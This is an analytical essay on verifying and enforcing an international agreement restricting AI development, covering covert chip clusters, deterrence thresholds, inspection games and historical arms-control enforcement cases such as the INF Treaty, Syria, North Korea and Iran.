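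Plan A would later make AI systems as good as top human experts available around the world, so a covert project might try to use them for its research. According to the plan, monitoring of permitted AI use would probably make this very hard to do undetected. *Introducing Plan A* adds that the data centers' outside connections would be so slow that copying a model's parameters out would take decades. These safeguards would have to work from the beginning, because they would not cover a copy made before the deal.

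### Hidden chips used together with declared ones

Besides using hidden chips, a state might do some forbidden work at declared sites, as part of activity that looks legal. One commenter quotes the plan as aiming for 99.99 percent confidence that inspectors have verified 99.9 percent of the compute, and complains that it gives no comparable figures for forbidden research hidden within permitted use. Even the remaining 0.1 percent would be 200,000 H100e if the total stock were 200 million, as large as the whole hidden cluster in the invented case.

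The MIRI proposal would restrict what a covert team could learn at declared sites. For any training run above 10²² FLOP, inspectors would receive the code and check that it used only approved techniques. A covert project would then have to use its own chips to test new methods above that scale. But the check would not cover smaller experiments, which have been enough for a large share of innovations.

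A state could also develop a better algorithm in secret, leave the agreement openly, and run the algorithm on its declared chips. If it had 10 million H100e at declared sites, its compute would jump 50-fold overnight, more than enough to make up a 30-fold gap. Tom Davidson, a critic of Plan A, has called such a stock of restrained compute "dry tinder". Plan A relies on the threat that the other side would destroy those data centers. The speed of the other parties' reaction would then matter more than how long the project could stay hidden.

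### How chip failures slow the project

Suppose the hidden cluster needs ten years of work at full strength and its owner can't replace chips that fail. If 5 percent of its chips fail each year, the job takes about 13.5 years. If 10 percent or more fail each year, the cluster can't finish, because its total output would never quite reach ten years of full-strength work. At 20 percent, its total output would be only about five years' worth.

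Chip failure matters less if the project's algorithms improve quickly. If a fifth of the chips failed each year while algorithmic efficiency tripled, the cluster's effective computing power would still grow 2.4-fold a year. Running chips less intensively might make them last longer, but it would also slow the work.

### Whether a slower project could still win

Plan A can work even if a hidden project makes some progress, because the legal projects would keep advancing. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing an interview about the plan in August 2026, report that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the legal ones. If everyone already has access to AI at the level of top human experts, a state that secretly reaches that level gains little.

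A member of the AI Futures Project imagines what could happen if governments stopped AI development altogether. In this scenario, a secret project has 100,000 AI chips in 2040, after negotiators have spent ten years failing to agree on how to restart progress. The project might be only a few years from automating AI research, and nobody else would have anything comparable. The same cluster would therefore be a greater threat than under a looser agreement, even though it would have fewer published algorithms to copy.

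A supporter of dismantling the chip industry replies that a smarter AI would not be enough to dominate the world, because its owner would probably need to build robots, weapons and more chips, which other states would notice. In Plan A, a large robot economy and enormous data centers would already exist, so a state with a secret advantage might have less left to build. It is hard to say which agreement is safer without knowing how much an AI could do before it needed visible factories.

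### The supervised shadow project

After ten years of restrictions, the parties might know very little about what a hidden team could have achieved. MIRI discusses the idea of a closely supervised "shadow" project to find out. International authorities would give it only as many chips as they thought a covert effort might have and watch how far it got.

The shadow team's results could be misleading. MIRI's guess at the number of unmonitored chips spans a factor of 50, so the team might have far too many or too few. If the team succeeded, that would show a project of that size could work, but failure would be weaker evidence that it couldn't, because a covert team might have a better idea or accept greater risks. The shadow team's methods could also leak and help a real cheater.

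The larger objection is that the shadow project might build the system the agreement exists to prevent. MIRI's researcher is undecided, and says the proposal sometimes sounds like "the good guys should chase a ghost off of a cliff" and sometimes like the ordinary practice of attacking one's own security to find its weaknesses. The researcher argues that if international supervision made it safe to develop superintelligence, there would be little need for the treaty. But the researcher also dislikes knowing nothing about a rival's progress for decades, and leaves the decision to the negotiators.

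A more limited version would avoid some of the danger. Each year, a supervised team could try to reproduce the abilities of an existing, well-understood model with as little compute as possible. This would measure how fast the hidden chips were gaining effective power, one of the most important unknowns in the argument, without creating a more capable system. The team would have to keep its methods secret because it would still be developing more efficient algorithms. The exercise also couldn't show how close a covert project was to a decisive result that nobody had yet achieved.

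## How much risk of detection deters a violator

A government that expects the other parties to detect its hidden project may still go ahead if it has much to gain and little to lose. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, written for RAND, Ikle (1960) argued that the risk of detection may not deter a violator unless it fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains.

### The deterrence threshold

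Set the value of complying at zero. A state that cheats and escapes punishment gains G. If the other parties punish it, it ends up worse off by L than if it had complied. If P is the chance of punishment, cheating is worth on average

(1 − P) × G − P × L

This is negative, so that cheating no longer pays, when

P > G / (G + L)

The right-hand side is the deterrence threshold, which depends only on how the loss compares with the gain. The last two columns of the table give the yearly chance of punishment needed to reach that threshold, if the years are independent and the project pays off only when it is finished.

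| Loss if punished | Deterrence threshold | Yearly chance needed, two-year project | Yearly chance needed, ten-year project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four times the gain | 20% | 11% | 2% |
| Equal to the gain | 50% | 29% | 7% |
| A quarter of the gain | 80% | 55% | 15% |

P is the probability of punishment, so it equals the detection probability only if a penalty always follows detection. The calculations here assume this, though it is doubtful.

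The loss needed to deter a violator depends on which detection probability is used. In the invented case of the hidden 200,000 H100e, at least one channel raises an alarm within two years 83 percent of the time if the channels are independent. If an alarm alone led to punishment, a loss of about a fifth of the gain would deter the state. If a common cause defeats every channel 30 percent of the time, the probability falls to 65 percent and the loss would have to be a little over half the gain. But the verifier would usually punish only after an accusation, and the ladder of queries and inspections described earlier leads to an accusation against 21 percent of cheaters a year, or about 38 percent over two years. The loss would then have to be more than one and a half times the gain.

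A project also becomes harder to deter as it nears completion. If the loss from punishment equals the gain from completing the project, and the yearly chance of punishment is 30 percent, a two-year project faces a total risk of 51 percent and is not worth starting. A state that has gone undetected for the first year faces only a 30 percent risk in the second, so it expects to gain more by finishing than by quietly giving up. Such a regime could deter new projects but fail to stop one that was under way when the agreement began.

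The violator's loss if caught, L, depends on how the other parties respond. Ikle's study covers world opinion, the injured country's political reaction, military measures to restore the situation that would have existed without an agreement, and measures that go further. If the others only restore that situation, the violator loses no more than the agreement was worth to it, so the states that value the agreement least are the hardest to deter.

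### Inspection games

The threshold assumes a fixed chance of punishment, but an inspector chooses when to visit and a violator chooses when to cheat, each trying to anticipate the other. Game theorists have studied this problem since the early 1960s. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) models an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as products from an assembly line or tremors under a nuclear test ban. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) traces the field's move to nuclear material accounting after 1968 and to agreements on missiles, conventional forces and chemical weapons after 1985.

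*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus 2004) describes one of the simplest of these games, in which a train passenger either pays the fare f or rides without a ticket and pays a fine b if an inspector checks him. Dodging the fare costs more on average than buying a ticket when the chance of a check exceeds f/b, which is 5 percent for a fare of €3 and a fine of €60. This is the same deterrence threshold as before, since the dodger gains €3 if he escapes and loses €57 more than an honest passenger if he is caught.

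Avenhaus reports that Munich's actual figures roughly fitted the rule. Yet in 1997 the city treasurer complained that inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus suspects that regular fare dodgers recognized the inspectors before being checked, so the checks were not truly random. Inspectors verifying an AI agreement would have the same problem if their visits followed a pattern.

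Arms inspectors usually have a limited number of visits, and the inspected state can count them. The smallest version of Dresher's inspection game has two periods and one inspection. The state wants to cheat once. It gains 1 if it succeeds and loses 1 if the inspector is there at the time. The inspector comes in the first period with probability p.

- If the state cheats in the first period, it expects (1 − p) − p, or 1 − 2p.
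- If it waits, the inspector has a chance p of using up the visit, after which the state can cheat safely and gain 1. Otherwise the inspector is sure to come in the second period, and the state complies and gains nothing. Waiting is therefore worth p.

The inspector minimizes the state's gain from the better of these options by making them equal. This gives p = 1/3 and an expected gain of 1/3 for the state. If the inspector instead tossed a coin to choose between the two periods, the state would wait and expect a gain of 1/2. Holding the visit back helps because an inspection that might still come can also deter a violation.

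The state's expected gain does not fall to zero, however large the penalty, because with fewer visits than periods there is always some chance that the visits run out before the last period.

### Why it helps to announce the inspection rate

If the inspector in this game were sure that the state would comply in the first period, he would save his visit for the second. The state could foresee this and cheat in the first. The state therefore sometimes cheats in any equilibrium.

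How often the state cheats depends on how bad a caught violation is for the inspector compared with a missed one. Catching a violation is better for him than missing it, but it still means that the agreement has failed. If a caught violation is half as bad for him as a missed one, the game has only one stable solution. The inspector inspects in the first period with probability 1/3, the state cheats in that period with probability 2/3, and the inspector's expected loss is two-thirds of the loss from a missed violation.

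Now suppose the inspector announces the rate of 1/3 in advance and leaves each decision to a random device that the state can check. The state's expected payoff is still 1/3 whether it cheats at once or waits, but the inspector could make waiting the better choice by raising the rate very slightly, so the state complies until the visit is used. It cheats only if the visit falls in the first period, which happens one time in three. The inspector visits as often as before but halves his expected loss.

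*A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non-constant-sum game* (Maschler, 1966) introduced this idea, and *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) extended it to any number of periods, visits and planned violations. The inspected state can't make a matching announcement, because saying it will cheat, say, 10 percent of the time would contradict its promise to comply.

The advantage comes from the inspector's commitment. Once the inspector believes that the state will comply, each visit looks like a waste of money, and an inspectorate facing budget cuts might quietly skip some. The announcement therefore works only if the state can confirm that the inspector keeps to it. Avenhaus and Okada (1992) write in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* that various international safeguards systems already tell the inspected party their procedures beforehand.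 Under an AI agreement, the verifier could announce the share of declared computing jobs it would re-run, then choose the jobs by a random draw that both sides could audit. The choice of jobs would stay secret until the draw.

### When the verifier also punishes honest states

False alarms make compliance less attractive. If an honest state has a chance a of wrongful punishment that costs it F, complying is worth −a × F instead of zero, and the threshold rises to

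P > (G + a × F) / (G + L)

The table applies this to a year of the invented case, using the earlier section's three rules for acting on alarms and assuming that wrongful punishment is as severe as deserved punishment.

| The verifier punishes after | Cheaters punished | Honest states punished | Smallest loss that deters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any alarm | 59% | 9.6% | 0.8 times the gain |
| Alarms from two channels | 18% | 0.38% | 4.6 times the gain |
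| An accusation at the end of the ladder | 21% | 0.02% | 3.7 times the gain |

Punishing after any alarm needs the smallest penalty to deter violations, but it punishes nearly one honest state in ten every year. An honest state would lose about 8 percent of G a year on average and might prefer to leave the agreement. The two stricter rules almost never punish an honest state but need a penalty about five times as large.

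Avenhaus shows that false alarms also bring back the inspector's incentive problem. If each false alarm leaves the inspector worse off and he is free not to verify, the state cheats with some positive probability. Avenhaus proposes a different kind of announcement, in which the inspector always verifies and declares how readily he will raise an alarm, choosing the lowest false-alarm probability at which the state is better off complying.

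In the chip-accounting example, where the records have a standard error of 165,000 H100e, the false-alarm probability the verifier must accept to deter a violation depends strongly on the penalty. If the loss from being caught is four times the gain from violating, the verifier can deter the state by acting on gaps above roughly 330,000 H100e, which gives a false-alarm probability of about 2.3 percent a year. If the loss only equals the gain, the verifier has to act on gaps above about 167,000 H100e and would punish 15.5 percent of honest states every year.

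If the announced rule works, every state complies and every alarm is false. The verifier would have to keep punishing states it had good reason to think innocent, or the rule would stop deterring. No government is likely to do this for long. The verifier can avoid this problem by using alarms only to start investigations, as long as those investigations can find real violations often enough.

### The covert adversary

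Cryptographers have built a similar idea into their definitions of security. They study protocols that let several parties compute something from their private data without revealing it to each other. Some protocols protect only against a participant who follows the rules but tries to learn more than they should. Others protect against a participant who may break the rules in any way, but these have required a lot of computation and communication.

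In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell add a participant between the one who follows the protocol but tries to learn extra information and the one who cheats regardless of the consequences. This participant is willing to cheat but doesn't want to be caught, which they think fits much business, political and diplomatic behavior. A protocol has a deterrence factor ε if the honest parties detect any attempt to cheat with a probability of at least ε. In their basic protocol, one party sends two scrambled copies of the computation and the other opens one at random to check it, which gives ε = 1/2. With ten copies, nine of which are opened, ε is 9/10. Two copies deter a party that would lose more by being caught than it would gain by cheating undetected, and ten deter one whose loss would be more than a ninth of its gain, so a designer can add copies until the deterrence is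 sufficient.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper by Cankaya, applies the model to monitoring data centers. It assumes the worst case, in which each side is a state that colludes with all its companies and has the most advanced hacking skills in the world. Blocking every attack by such an opponent would require perfect security everywhere, but random checks may be enough to deter a cheater who has to stay secret.

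The comparison with cryptography is imperfect because Aumann and Lindell's definition requires that the protocol accuse only participants who cheated, and AI monitoring equipment doesn't guarantee that. Cankaya warns that a cheater who can blame a malfunction has less to fear. If other governments accept that excuse half the time, a 50 percent chance of detection becomes a 25 percent chance of punishment, and the loss needed to deter cheating rises from one to three times the gain from it. Later cryptographic work addresses this by giving the honest party a certificate of cheating that can convince outsiders and can't be forged to frame an innocent party. No comparable certificate exists for most evidence about data centers.

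A state could also practice on replicas of the monitoring system and attack the real one only after its method worked reliably. Cankaya mentions this but thinks evasion would still be difficult, because an attacker would have to get past every layer on each attempt. Like sampling at declared sites, the protocol offers no protection against a cluster the verifier doesn't know about.

### Certainty against severity

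In the threshold formula, a severe penalty can make up for a low chance of punishment. A verifier with a 1 percent chance of punishing a cheater could in principle deter him with a loss 99 times the gain. The economist Gary Becker made this argument about crime in *Crime and Punishment* (1968), assuming that offenders weigh the expected penalty against the gain. Since catching people is expensive and fines cost little to impose, rare but heavy punishment looks efficient.

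Daniel Nagin, a criminologist who has repeatedly reviewed the research on crime, concludes that the likelihood of getting caught deters more effectively than the severity of the punishment. Becker's framework is consistent with this if offenders like taking risks.

The formula gives another reason to favor certainty over severity, which applies even to a state indifferent to risk. If a caught violator loses the prize G as well as suffering the penalty L, raising P by a tenth reduces the value of cheating by 0.1 × P × (G + L), while raising L by a tenth reduces it by only 0.1 × P × L. The increase in P has 1.25 times the effect when L is four times G, and five times the effect when L is a quarter of G. Certainty therefore matters most when the prize is large compared with any penalty the other parties could impose, as many people believe is true of advanced AI.

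The research on crime is about individuals, most of whom can expect the police and courts to act in a familiar way. A government deciding whether to hide an AI cluster would face no court, would have few comparable cases to learn from, and could spend months on the decision with help from its intelligence service. The finding is therefore at most suggestive about states. A state might even take the severity of a penalty more seriously than a burglar does, since it has officials whose job is to think about unlikely disasters. But a harsher penalty would probably also do more harm to those imposing it, and the cheater might doubt that they would go through with it.

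### What the threshold leaves out

If a lead in AI gave its owner lasting dominance, the gain from a violation, G, might be so large that no realistic risk of detection would deter it. If G is 100 times the loss from being caught, the chance of detection must be about 99 percent to deter. Daley (2026) concedes in *Proving the Negative* that a large enough lead could confer a durable and decisive advantage, and that the leading state would then have no incentive to join in monitoring.

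However, G is what a state can expect to gain from cheating undetected, which is less than the prize if the project might fail. If only one undetected project in ten would succeed, a prize of 100 times the loss becomes an expected gain of ten times the loss, and the threshold falls to 91 percent. An unlimited prize therefore defeats deterrence only if the hidden project has a real chance of winning it. Slowing the project strengthens deterrence by lowering its chance of success and giving the verifier more time. In the earlier illustration, the 94 percent chance of catching a 13-year project would deter a state whose gain was up to about 15 times its loss, while the 71 percent chance of catching a project of five and a half years would deter it only if the gain was less than 2.4 times the loss.

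A state may also expect complying to leave it worse off, because it thinks it will fall behind or suspects its rival of cheating. If it expects to lose C by complying, the threshold becomes (G + C) / (G + L). When L is four times G, the threshold is 20 percent if C is zero and 40 percent if C equals G. Once C is as large as L, no probability of punishment is high enough to deter cheating, because getting caught is no worse than complying. Mutual suspicion could therefore start a race even if neither side had wanted to cheat. Verification has to reassure each party about the other's compliance as well as deter it from cheating, and a false accusation could undermine that reassurance.

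Threats can also make matters worse after a violation has begun. A leader who expects a devastating penalty if discovered has a reason to finish the project faster and no reason to admit the violation. A lower penalty for a state that admits a violation and opens the site to inspectors would give it a reason to come forward, although it would also make starting a violation a little less risky.

Deterrence depends on how likely leaders think detection is, and they may be wrong. A ruler whose security service assures him that nobody will talk might put the chance of detection at 10 percent when it is really 60. He might also overestimate the chance if he overrates foreign spies. Open channels, such as inspections at an announced rate, are easier for him to assess than secret ones. Intelligence may be the channel most likely to catch a hidden cluster, but revealing its capabilities would help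 a violator evade it.

Attitudes to risk vary as well. The formula assumes a leader who would accept any gamble with a positive average payoff. A cautious leader would reject many of these gambles, while one who expected to lose power anyway might accept very poor odds. A verifier can't know who will govern the other states in ten years, so a regime that only just meets the threshold could fail to deter a future leader.

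Fear of AI could lower the gain from a violation. In the online discussion of Plan A, one participant argues that governments worried enough to sign a strict agreement would probably not want to run a covert project. Another replies that states that thought AI very dangerous would set a lower limit but still be tempted to exceed it, because each could gain power from an AI somewhat stronger than the level best for everyone.

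Both can be right, depending on how a leader weighs the danger. If he would lose four times as much from punishment as he would gain by cheating, the threshold is 20 percent. If he also sees a 10 percent chance that the secret AI will cause a disaster, with a loss four times the size of the gain, his expected gain falls by half (0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5) and the threshold drops to 11 percent. At a 20 percent chance of disaster, he expects no gain at all. But the threshold falls only if he fears his own AI. A leader who trusts his scientists and fears only the rival's AI would have more reason to cheat.

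### How governments have decided what is enough

No government is known to have worked out a deterrence threshold and negotiated until the inspections met it. The best-known argument over the number of inspections took place in early 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union were discussing a ban on all nuclear tests. According to Daley, seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so Washington wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. It asked for seven visits a year, and Nikita Khrushchev offered three. Moscow had reason to fear that inspectors would also spy.

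Daley writes that each number reflected how much uncertainty a government was willing to accept, not a technical calculation. The two governments also disagreed over inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty, and they never agreed on a comprehensive ban. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the ones that needed inspections.

An inspection game with invented numbers can show how much the difference between three and seven visits a year might have mattered. Suppose there are 20 unexplained tremors a year, any of which might be a secret test, and a cheater would lose four times as much if caught as it would gain if not. Cheating is then deterred if each tremor has more than a 20 percent chance of being inspected. Three visits cover 15 percent of the tremors on average and seven cover 35 percent, so only the proposal for seven exceeds the threshold. The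 cheater can also wait for the visits to run out. By von Stengel's formulas, an inspector who announces the best possible inspection rates has about a 42 percent chance of using up three visits before the last tremor, but about a 4 percent chance of using up seven.

Part of the difficulty is that the quota is fixed. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could instead set an overall frequency of inspection and use a public random draw. If each tremor had slightly more than a 20 percent chance of a visit, the inspectors would average just over four visits a year, and the cheater would never know that a violation was safe. The number of visits would vary, however, and in about 9 percent of years it would be seven or more. It is unclear whether Moscow would have accepted such a lottery. For AI, a quota of challenge inspections would be a weakness mainly against short violations, such as a forbidden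 training run of a few weeks, because a cluster that runs for years would still be there when the next year's quota began.

Later American governments argued about the standard as well as the numbers. In 1981 Eugene Rostow, who directed the US arms control agency under President Reagan, said that the administration would try to keep ambiguous situations to a minimum. Paul Nitze, Reagan's adviser on arms control, gave the Senate a more forgiving standard in 1988. He said that verification was effective if the United States could detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit of the violation.

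Nitze's standard allows a verifier to miss small violations. It also focuses on denying the cheater the gain rather than punishing him, so deterrence depends less on how much the others can hurt him. A hidden AI cluster would become a significant breach only when its project came close to a dangerous result. A verifier that took several years to find a project needing a decade could therefore still meet the standard, but it might fail if better algorithms shortened the project to three years.

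The standard can't settle the matter, because someone has to decide what counts as significant. Opponents of a test ban pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion by detonating it in a large underground cavity. This was possible, but how much it mattered depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents chose the assumptions most favorable to the cheater and treated any remaining risk as disqualifying, while supporters stressed how hard the trick would be and what would happen to a state caught trying it. Daley expects the same dispute over AI, about how large an undeclared training run the verifier must detect, how reliably and how soon. Some objections will expose real defects, and others will be attempts to kill the agreement by demanding impossible engineering.

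Daley also expects the demands to reinforce each other. A state that fears spying limits the data it provides, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Critics at home use the doubt to ask for more intrusive checks, which increase the fear of spying. He proposes that a jointly trusted panel test the monitoring methods and publish its conclusions with uncertainty ranges, but keep the details of evasion secret. The panel could estimate the probability of detecting a violation of a given size, though the governments would still have to judge what the violation was worth to the other side.

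## Whether a detected violation would be punished

The calculations so far assume that the other parties always punish the violations they detect. Fred Iklé, who wrote the 1960 RAND study, doubted this in *After Detection – What?* (1961). He complained that the arms control debate dwelt on detecting violations and neglected what would happen afterwards. He argued that a government that thought it could "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction" would cheat even if inspectors were very likely to catch it.

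### Iklé's program to deter evasion

*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question* (Roberts, 2001) summarizes the reactions to a violation that Iklé considered. Iklé expected little from world opinion, because people forget quickly. He thought economic and political sanctions would impress a cautious violator more than an adventurous one, and that the injured country might drop them to protect policies it cared about more. International organizations could help keep up the pressure, but a violator could exploit their weaknesses. He concluded that sanctions were unlikely to work without military measures to support them.

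Iklé divided military measures into two kinds, one of which is restorative. Restorative measures return the injured country to the position it would have held without the agreement. The violator risks almost nothing, since it gains if it is not caught and is no worse off if it is. Iklé described its attitude as "heads you lose, tails we're even". The loss L in the formula for the deterrence threshold is then zero, which makes the threshold 100 percent, so anything short of certain punishment fails to deter.

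Punitive measures go further. The injured country treats the violation as evidence of aggressive intent and builds up its forces until the violator is weaker than it would have been had it complied. This deters better, but the injured country must pay for more weapons and accept a greater risk of an arms race. Iklé called this a "double sacrifice" and doubted that governments would make it.

By 2001 the United States had joined more than 30 arms control measures, and treaties had acquired review conferences, inspectorates and sanctions. Roberts thought governments were better prepared to respond to violations than in 1961. But he found few cases in which they had brought a violator back into compliance, except after a change of regime, as in Russia.

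### The response probability

The response probability, R, is the chance that a detected violation brings a penalty that hurts the violator. If D is the detection probability, the chance of punishment is D × R, and cheating no longer pays when

D × R > G / (G + L)

In the invented case, the five channels together have a 59 percent chance of detecting the hidden 200,000 H100e within a year. If the other parties respond to half of the violations they detect, the chance of punishment is 29 percent. That chance deters a violation only if the loss is at least 2.4 times the gain.

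| Response probability | Chance of punishment, with 59% detection | Smallest loss that deters | The same, if detection were certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 59% | 0.7 times the gain | Any loss |
| 75% | 44% | 1.3 times | 0.33 times |
| 50% | 29% | 2.4 times | Equal to the gain |
| 25% | 15% | 5.8 times | 3 times |
| 10% | 6% | 16 times | 9 times |

The last column shows the limit of what better monitoring can achieve. If the other parties respond to only a quarter of detected violations, the penalty has to be three times the gain to deter cheating, even when inspectors catch every cheater.

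A verifier should usually try to raise the lower of two probabilities, the chance that a violation is detected and the chance that a detected violation is punished. If these are 59 and 25 percent, adding ten points to the first raises the overall chance of punishment from 15 to 17 percent, while adding ten points to the second raises it to 21 percent. Plans for verifying AI agreements deal mostly with detection.

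The formula also assumes that a punished state loses what it hoped to gain. That is true if the others shut the hidden cluster down, but sanctions might leave it running. A violator that is punished but keeps its gain is deterred only if the loss from punishment exceeds G / (D × R). In the invented case, this raises the smallest loss that deters from 2.4 to 3.4 times the gain.

R can also depend on how the verifier found out. Suppose the parties respond to 80 percent of violations when they can publish the evidence and to 20 percent when they can't. If they can publish the evidence for half of detections, R is 50 percent. If a cheater hides mainly from the channels that produce publishable evidence, so that four-fifths of detections rest on evidence the parties can't publish, R falls to 32 percent and the chance of punishment to 19 percent, even if D stays the same.

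### Where a response can fail

A joint response takes roughly five steps, all of which must succeed. If each step had an 87 percent chance of success once the earlier ones had succeeded, all five would succeed only about half the time.

A government that detects a violation may keep quiet to protect an agent or a method. If the evidence came from an ally's intelligence service, the ally usually has to agree before anyone passes it on. Under the MIRI draft, the technical body would also have to give the United States and China everything it receives, without filtering. If Washington gave it evidence of a hidden Chinese cluster, Beijing would see that evidence too, although another clause protects the identity of whistleblowers. States have sometimes taken the risk of sharing intelligence. Scher and colleagues note that the IAEA received satellite images and documents from its members about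 undeclared nuclear work in Iran, and that member intelligence also led it to demand a special inspection in North Korea.

**Convincing others.** Roberts reports that many allies of the United States had come to distrust its evidence. In the 1980s the Reagan administration failed to persuade them that the Soviet Union and its proxies were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. The Clinton administration had similar trouble after it bombed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan. Roberts adds that some allies probably found it more convenient to dispute the evidence than to join in punishing a violator. Even a government that accepts the evidence can get caught up in arguing over details. In 1983 the Republican senator Malcolm Wallop complained that the debate over Soviet violations was "quibbling over technical and legalistic trivia" while neglecting the state of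 American forces.

**Agreeing on a penalty.** A violation may threaten only some of the parties. Roberts observes that Middle Eastern states took little interest in North Korea's nuclear program and East Asian states little in Iraq's. A covert project to build superintelligence could endanger everyone, but governments would act on that danger only if they believed in it.

Sanctions hurt the countries that impose them as well as the target, and military measures risk war. These harms and risks come at once, while the benefit of deterring the next violator comes later and goes mostly to other countries.

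In 2001 Roberts described nearly a decade of unsuccessful efforts to restore compliance in Iraq and North Korea. A hidden AI project might need only two or three years, so enforcement might not come in time.

A state that acts alone can skip the second and third steps. This makes a response more likely, but it also removes the check other governments provide against a wrong accusation.

### Russia and the INF Treaty

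In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km, and by 1991 they had destroyed nearly 2,700. In 2014 the US government publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty with a new cruise missile. The State Department repeated the finding in its next three yearly reports, according to Russia Matters, while Russia denied it and began to deploy the missile. NATO's members jointly endorsed the accusation in December 2018, and the United States left the treaty in August 2019.

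The response was restorative in Iklé's sense. Russia kept its missiles, and the United States regained the right to build its own. Washington had another reason to leave the treaty, since it wanted to match the missiles of China, which the treaty had never bound. Russia had good reason to think it could tolerate such a response.

If an AI agreement had the same five-year delay between accusation and withdrawal, the hidden cluster in the invented case would finish its two-year run three years before the other parties acted.

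### Syria and the Chemical Weapons Convention

Syria had not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention when a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people in August 2013. The United States threatened to bomb the country, then agreed with Russia on a plan for Syria to join the convention and give up its chemical weapons. By June 2014 ships had removed about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals.

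Syria did not give up all its chemical weapons. International investigators concluded that its forces had used chlorine as a weapon in 2014 and 2015 and sarin in April 2017. Three days after the sarin attack, the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base. Russia vetoed an extension of the investigators' mandate that November, and in April 2018 American, British and French forces struck chemical weapons sites after another attack. The convention's members suspended Syria's voting rights in April 2021. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the new government promised to give up what remained.

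Threatening force against Syria achieved more than using it. Syria surrendered most of its declared stockpile to avoid an attack, but limited strikes afterwards did not make it comply fully. The case also shows how much a powerful protector can help a violator. In an AI agreement, the United States and China could each protect a friendly state from punishment.

### North Korea and Iran

In 1992 IAEA inspectors found signs that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it had declared. When the agency demanded a special inspection in early 1993, North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The crisis ended in October 1994 with the Agreed Framework, which froze North Korea's plutonium production. According to Roberts, the American negotiator Robert Gallucci said sanctions played an important part in bringing North Korea to the agreement. The agreement broke down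 in 2002, after Washington accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea left the treaty in January 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

The response delayed the bomb by perhaps eight years but did not prevent it. A similar delay to a hidden AI project would be a considerable success if the legal projects, or safety research, moved ahead in the meantime.

The IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005, and the UN Security Council imposed sanctions from 2006. The United States and Israel reportedly used a computer program called Stuxnet to destroy many of Iran's centrifuges in 2010. Iran accepted limits in 2015 in return for relief from most sanctions, and the United States abandoned that deal in 2018. In June 2025 Israel bombed Iran's nuclear facilities, and the United States joined nine days later.

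Iran's violation brought sanctions, sabotage, a negotiated deal and finally bombing, but the bombing came almost 20 years after the finding. North Korea, which had obtained a bomb by then, has not faced a comparable attack. The two countries differ in many other ways, including the number of South Koreans within range of North Korean artillery. Still, a government comparing the two cases might conclude that a violator is safest once it has the weapon.

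### What the choice of cases hides

These cases are famous because the violations lasted for years and embarrassed the other parties. Treaty members also settle small violations in private, and few people remember them.

The most relevant missing cases are the violations that governments considered but did not commit. Suppose ten governments are tempted to cheat. Seven correctly expect an 80 percent chance of a serious response and comply, while three correctly expect a 20 percent chance and cheat. A historian who studied only the violations would estimate the probability of a serious response at 20 percent, although the average over all ten governments is 62 percent. Repeat offenders add to the distortion, because a sample of violations gives them more weight than states that have never cheated. For example, Schneider (2026), writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American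 think tank, says that the Soviet Union and Russia "have had a very bad record of compliance".

*Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (National Institute for Public Policy, 2018), the same institute's more systematic comparison, has a similar bias. It examines Germany after the Treaty of Versailles, an illegal Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, Iraq and North Korea. The institute says it chose cases in which nobody disputes the violation and events unfolded over years. This makes it easier to trace how violators and enforcers reacted to each other, but it leaves out disputed accusations, where convincing others is most likely to fail. The sample may therefore overstate the response probability in that respect.

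Researchers can also misjudge whether enforcement worked. The United States and Britain bombed Iraq in 1998 after it had obstructed inspectors, and in 2001 Roberts still counted Iraq as a stubborn violator. Searchers learned after the 2003 invasion that Iraq had not rebuilt its nuclear program, so enforcement had achieved more than the enforcers knew. Iraq also kept facing penalties for weapons it no longer had, and wrongful punishment weakens deterrence.

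For these reasons, nobody can estimate the probability of a response from the historical record. The cases are more useful for showing how responses fail and how long they take.

### The MIRI draft's path to the use of force

Under the MIRI draft, a state that receives a complaint would have 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain itself, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. The Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, could then order a challenge inspection, and the suspected state would have to grant access within 24 hours. If the council found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, make the violator give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions.

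Protective Actions include sabotage by hacking, seizure of chip clusters and military attacks on AI hardware. Except in emergencies, a state would first have to try measures such as restrictions on trade and assets, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. A state with credible evidence could act without the council's approval, and the council would review the action afterwards.

MIRI thinks leaders would carry out these threats if they believed that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. They would tell other states to accept monitoring or lose their AI infrastructure, even if the target regarded an attack as grounds for retaliation. MIRI calls this "verification at gunpoint". Unlike sanctions, an attack removes the danger directly, so the attacker benefits even if the attack doesn't deter later violators.

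The draft also has provisions to limit escalation. They rule out conquest and regime change, and they require the attacker to state publicly what it is targeting and what would end the attack. The parties would promise in advance not to retaliate.

However, the target of a Protective Action would usually be a state that had already broken the agreement, so its promise not to retaliate would offer little assurance. Scher and colleagues cite Iraq and Iran as precedents, but neither had nuclear weapons. Roberts points out that Iklé wrote when the prospect of mutual nuclear destruction ruled out punitive strikes on the Soviet Union, and that such strikes became thinkable only against weaker states. The same prospect would constrain enforcement of an agreement between the United States and China.

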